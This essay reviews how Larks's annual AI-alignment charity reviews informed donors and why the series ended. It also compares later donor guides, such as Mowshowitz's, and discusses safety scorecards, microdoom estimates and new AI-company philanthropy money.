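| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.98 |

The large gap between the top three companies and the rest is more informative than the order within each group. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same letter grade, although their scores were further apart than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people and is the area closest to Larks's concerns.

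Safety research is only one thing the panel considers in that area. A company could publish several excellent papers and still get a poor grade because it has no credible plan for the systems it is trying to build. Larks's reviews would have covered the papers, and the index covers the missing plan, but readers can't tell from either how much safety research a company produces for its money.

The results also depend on what the reviewers grade. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated how well companies manage risk and gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. FLI's index that month had them in the opposite order, with a C- for Google DeepMind and a D for Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead on both scorecards, so that result is more reliable than the order of the companies below them.

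Grades like these are most useful to legislators deciding what to require of companies and to customers comparing them. They are harder for a job seeker to use, because a low grade could mean that a company badly needs safety researchers or that its leaders would ignore them. Leike's departure from OpenAI suggests that even the head of a safety team may have limited influence, so an applicant has reason to ask what the team can stop or change.

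Scorecards could also discourage companies from looking for problems. In 2021 Larks mentioned an argument by the writer Nir Eyal about leaked Facebook research suggesting that the company's products made some users unhappy. If Facebook had never studied the question, there would have been nothing to leak. The index partly avoids this problem by crediting companies for assessing risks and sharing information, but a company that publishes an alarming test result may still get more bad press than one that never ran the test.

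The index mostly confirms that small donors have little influence over the important decisions. Funding more scorecards is one way to influence those decisions, but FLI has little need of a $5,000 gift. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth at least $25 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

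## What the reviews influenced and what donors used afterwards

At the end of the 2021 edition, Larks asked readers to say whether the review had informed their donations, and to tell the charities too. Some did, occasionally years later, but they mostly gave no amounts, and no total exists for the donations the reviews influenced.

Larks described this feedback in July 2023, after Eevee🔹 asked in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023) why nobody did for humanity's long-term future what GiveWell does for global health. Larks replied that the reviews had been a version of this. When another forum member asked whether donors had made specific decisions because of the reviews, Larks said the highlight was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Larks had learned of it long afterwards and knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

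There is better evidence that people read and liked the reviews. In December 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism gave that year's edition first place, worth $999, in a monthly prize for forum posts. The six voters were the forum's three moderators and three of its most popular writers. The announcement praised Larks for advising people how to read the post, hiding the conclusion, and disclosing connections to the organizations. Neither the prize nor the praise shows that anyone donated differently because of the post.

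Forum votes are also a weak measure of the reviews' influence. The 2021 edition has 176 points, while a two-minute post from 2024, in which Larks linked to the writer Gwern's remarks about China and the AI race, got 126 points. Larks had complained in 2023 that posts requiring much less effort also did well.

The comments are mostly grateful, but many came from people with a professional interest. A BERI board member thanked Larks for the 2021 edition while correcting a mistake about who advised another fund. A grantmaker supplied a new chart of where its grants had gone and praised the care Larks had taken. These commenters had reason to read their own entries closely, so their comments are weak evidence of how donors used the rest of the reviews.

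One person in the 2023 discussion said the lack of an evaluator was among several reasons for not moving any donations to long-term causes. This suggests some demand for reviews, although six years of reviews had evidently not led this donor to give to those causes.

### Small gifts beside large funders

By Larks's estimates for 2021, Open Philanthropy granted about $68.5 million for AI work over twelve months and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) granted about $13.8 million, for a total of about $82.3 million. SFF gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

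If 100 readers had each given $5,000 because of the 2021 review, their $500,000 would have been 0.6% of what those two funders spent on AI, but more than GCRI's entire spending that year, $415,000. The reviews could therefore have mattered a lot to one small charity while barely changing the field's total funding.

The large funders' money was also concentrated. Two grants made up 86% of Open Philanthropy's AI funding: $47 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and $12 million to CHAI. That left about $9.5 million for all its other AI grants. SFF's largest gift, $2.1 million, went to the Long-Term Future Fund, which Larks also chose that year.

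Influencing a large funder could have achieved more than persuading small donors. If the review had led Open Philanthropy to move 1% of its AI money to something better, that would have been $685,000. There is no evidence that this happened, but Larks also examined how large funders spent their money. In 2021 Larks looked up the first two classes of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship, which funds doctoral students. More than half of the fellows seemed to have published nothing relevant to AI safety in three years, and only two had worked on a paper that Larks considered highly relevant.

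Open Philanthropy told Larks that the fellowship was partly meant to build a community, but Larks saw little sign that the fellows worked together. Larks's check of their work was quick, based on abstracts from the fellows' websites, and would have missed anyone who started working on safety later. Still, few people were in a position to publish even a quick check. Larks noted that almost everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had taken its money or might want to.

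### What readers thought was missing

Alex Flint's *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* was the most detailed response to the series. Flint was impressed that Larks drew conclusions about the field and about donations, which he thought was much harder than summarizing a year of papers. He also approved of Larks's refusal to score organizations by counting papers.

Flint's main doubt was how to recognize valuable research. He wanted to fund what he called "deep" work, meaning technical work that improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He suspected that the papers in the review varied hugely in depth, and he did not know how to tell quickly which were deep. Even with years of hindsight, he found it very hard to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the field.

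This is a serious problem for the reviews because Larks had to judge each paper within months. If hindsight barely helps, donors should give less weight to a single year's review and more to whether several knowledgeable readers agree.

Flint also thought Larks's theory of how the field would succeed, which Larks called a research flywheel, was "completely wrong". In this theory, researchers find interesting problems, which attract new people. Solving some of those problems brings prestige, which attracts more people, and the cycle repeats. Flint compared the field to a company or a large body of computer code, where growth usually makes important work harder because people struggle to ignore the mess around them.

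The disagreement affects how much credit some papers deserve. Larks liked *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as an easy way into the field for mainstream researchers. That is a benefit if the flywheel works, but if Flint is right, attracting people through prestige could do harm.

A commenter, Linda, replied that noise is less of a problem in research than in a company, and that someone at MIRI had told her he hardly read other people's work. She thought the pressure to publish constantly did more than noise to keep academics from deep work. Flint then narrowed his claim, saying he was happy to help anyone who wanted to work on safety but distrusted growth through incentives such as prestige. The narrower claim is more convincing because researchers can ignore a bad paper more easily than programmers can ignore bad code in their own program, while funders and job seekers respond to prestige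 in any field.

Another reader questioned Larks's mild preference for funding groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which Larks considered expensive and too popular with local funders. The reader suggested comparing similar organizations in different places, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind. Larks doubted that there were enough organizations for a reliable comparison, and argued that a reviewer who has read a group's research learns little more from its location. Larks also admitted to having probably supported Bay Area groups more often than others, and had given to MIRI and CHAI, both in Berkeley.

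The commenter who asked Larks for a full ranking in 2021 also wanted to know where people should work and which organizations were good enough to fund. Larks's comparisons did not answer the last question, because a group that makes AI more dangerous could still rank above one that does even more harm.

### Why the series ended

By 2021 Larks was struggling with the workload. In that edition's introduction, Larks attributed its shortcuts to a day job, other projects, "the miracle of life" and computer games. Larks was spending more time collecting scattered information and less time analyzing it. To help, Larks advertised for a research assistant to email organizations, search their websites and fill in a spreadsheet. The Centre for Effective Altruism had once briefly expressed interest in the idea, and Larks thought it might be possible to find funding.

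There was no 2022 edition. In the 2023 discussion, Larks said the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it had never been clear how many people they helped. Larks did not cite the shortage of good groups needing small donations as a reason for stopping.

Austin, who worked at Manifund, offered in the same discussion to pay Larks for the past reviews or to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023. Larks published no further editions but was still posting on the forum in January 2025.

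### Why nobody built a replacement

Ozzie Gooen, who had worked with Sempere on evaluations, gave several reasons in the discussion that Eevee🔹 started. He said that most of the money came from a few funders, while GiveWell serves many small donors. He added that people who could evaluate organizations well usually preferred to work for Open Philanthropy or do research themselves, and that the field's friendliness discouraged frank criticism. Joel Becker, who had taken early steps toward an evaluator, said that funders' lack of interest had held that work back.

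A participant named Jason thought evaluators work best when charities have track records, do much the same thing for years and can use more money, and that charities working on the long-term future met these conditions much less often. Failing the first two conditions is a reasonable objection to a permanent list of recommended charities, but a weaker one to Larks's approach, which started again each year with new papers and budgets.

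Someone else proposed judging only things like research quality and workplace culture, and letting donors decide which problems mattered most. Jason asked how many subfields agree on what good research is. Flint's difficulty with depth suggests that alignment lacked such agreement.

Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, was more hopeful and said he would love to fund a good evaluator. He wanted it to estimate how much each kind of work reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. His unit was the microdoom, a reduction of one in a million. As a rough example, he gave a campaign for AI regulation a 4% chance of success and guessed that the new law would lower the risk by one percentage point:

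$$0.04 \times 0.01 = 0.0004,$$

or 400 microdooms.

For comparison, he estimated the value of a year's research by an average participant in MATS, a training program for safety researchers. He assumed that the field had so far put in 3,000 years of work and solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it would be half of what humanity needs. If the participant is as productive as the field's average researcher, a year's work is worth

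$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{3000} \approx 0.0000017,$$

or about 1.7 microdooms.

The campaign looks about 240 times as valuable, but Larsen called both estimates terrible. He pointed out that a badly designed law could raise the risk by five points instead of lowering it by one. Suppose the chance of that, if the law passes, is $p$. The campaign does good on average only if

$$(1-p) \times 1 > p \times 5,$$

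which means that $p$ must be below one in six. A donor who thinks a quarter of such laws would backfire should therefore oppose the campaign. Larsen also left out costs, so his numbers cannot show which of the two is the better use of a donation.

CEvans, a skeptic in the discussion, thought such figures could help grantmakers clarify their own views but would mislead less informed donors. That seems right when only a single number is published. A calculation with visible assumptions is more useful, because donors can see that their opinion of the law's design matters more than anything they could learn from the campaign's accounts.

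### Later guides to organizations

Some donor guides still assessed organizations one by one after Larks stopped. Sempere had done the same in 2021, shortly before the last Larks review, in a set of short evaluations of organizations working on the long-term future. One of these organizations was ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or similar disaster. Sempere asked for its staff count and budget but got no answer, and he could not find the budget on its website. He therefore could not tell whether its research was good value, and suggested that independent experts assess the research.

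SFF gave ALLFED $1.2 million that year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who helped recommend SFF's grants, questioned ALLFED several times before deciding to support it. Four years later he thought essentially all his concerns remained and that someone should still investigate the technical details. A donor reading both evaluators would have learned what the charity hoped to do and why it might matter, but not whether its science was sound.

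Mowshowitz found few good opportunities in 2021, a shortage that also frustrated Larks that year. By the time Mowshowitz published his first guide, *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), the shortage had largely gone away, as SFF had more than twice as many applicants and nearly all of them wanted to grow.

One reason was that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had stopped making several kinds of grants by 2024, including grants to right-leaning think tanks, to research on whether AI systems can have feelings, and to organizations such as MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Good Ventures still provided more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

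The second guide, Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), groups organizations by the kind of work they do. Each entry lists the organization's focus, its leader, how much money it could use and how confident Mowshowitz is in recommending it. It differs from a Larks review in several ways:

| | Larks, 2021 | Mowshowitz, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Papers, public information and emailed questions | Grant applications, earlier knowledge and other people's opinions |
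| Treatment of research | A paragraph on each selected paper | Usually a general opinion of the group's work |
| Need for money | Spending, reserves and runway | Low (under about $250,000), medium, or high (over about $2 million) |
| Conflicts of interest | One warning covering every organization | Disclosed in individual entries |
| Groups the author considers poor choices | Usually still have an entry | Left out without comment |
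| Conclusion | The author's own donation | A confidence level for each group and one top choice |

Mowshowitz rarely discusses individual papers. He had high confidence in Timaeus, which does interpretability research, but admitted he was "not so great at evaluating papers directly". He relied partly on its advisers, on praise from researchers including John Wentworth, and on evidence that Timaeus had influenced work at leading companies. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes readers depend on a social network, a dependence Larks had tried to avoid by reading the papers.

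Larks had no time to review Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda in 2018. MIRI later changed its focus, and Kosoy's group, CORAL, had to raise its own money. The 2025 guide lists CORAL with high confidence and a medium need for funding, but Mowshowitz wrote that he, too, had decided not to spend the time that such theoretical work requires.

He handled conflicts of interest more informatively than Larks could in 2021. His top choice was Lightcone, and he disclosed that he sat on the board of its former parent organization, published on its website and had known its staff for years. He also listed his own charity and blog first, under a heading that made the connection obvious. Readers can discount these recommendations without distrusting all the others. They learn less from his omissions, because a missing organization may be one he disliked, one he had never heard of or one that asked to be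 left out.

Mowshowitz's funding bands show how much money a group could use but, unlike runway, not how soon it will need more. A donor with $5,000 may not care whether a group could use $3 million or $30 million, but will want to know if it is about to run out. Mowshowitz sometimes also indicated how urgent the need was. For example, he marked the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, as needing nothing at the moment, although he thought very highly of it.

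Mowshowitz also told donors not to think only about what the next dollar would buy. For example, two charities might each have $900,000, a main program that costs $900,000 and a side project that costs $100,000. The first pays for its main program and asks donors to fund the side project. The second pays for its side project first and tells donors that its main program is $100,000 short. A donor who looks only at the next dollar will prefer the second charity, and so reward it for putting its best work at risk.

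Larks's use of runway as a sign of urgency could have created the same incentive. But Larks often gave to CHAI despite its large reserves, so a charity could not count on being rewarded for running low on money. Mowshowitz's advice, taken too far, can instead leave popular groups with money they will not spend for years. He still recommended some deliberate overfunding because it frees good people from constant fundraising, and he liked the idea of rewarding past work.

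Some individual donors also publish their reasoning. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens explained his priorities and briefly reviewed relevant organizations, as he had the year before. He had already decided to focus on AI policy and advocacy, after writing a separate report on that part of the field. Unlike Larks, who started with the organizations and compared very different kinds of work, Dickens chose the kind of work first. This makes the comparisons easier, but is little help to donors who would rather fund technical research.

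### New money from governments and AI companies

The field's funders have become more varied since 2021. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, SFF distributed $34.3 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI safety. That would be about $29.5 million, roughly twice Larks's estimate for 2021. Governments also fund research. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that its Alignment Project had raised £27 million with its partners and chosen its first 60 projects.

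Money from AI companies could soon exceed all of this. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organizations in the world.

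Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Pollard described charities in global health and animal welfare that were also hoping for a share. He also cited Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to planned giving. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year, more than four times what Open Philanthropy and SFF together spent on AI in 2021. The amount could also be much smaller, since share prices can fall and people can change their plans.

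Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, some of them will, like Larks's readers, have money to give and little time to investigate, but the sums will be far larger. Mowshowitz thought company researchers were especially well placed to judge technical safety work. He encouraged them to compare notes with people they trust and warned against leaving every decision to large foundations. But an employee who still owns Anthropic shares could lose money if a policy charity succeeds in restricting the company, so anyone who relies on that employee's advice about policy groups should know about the shares.
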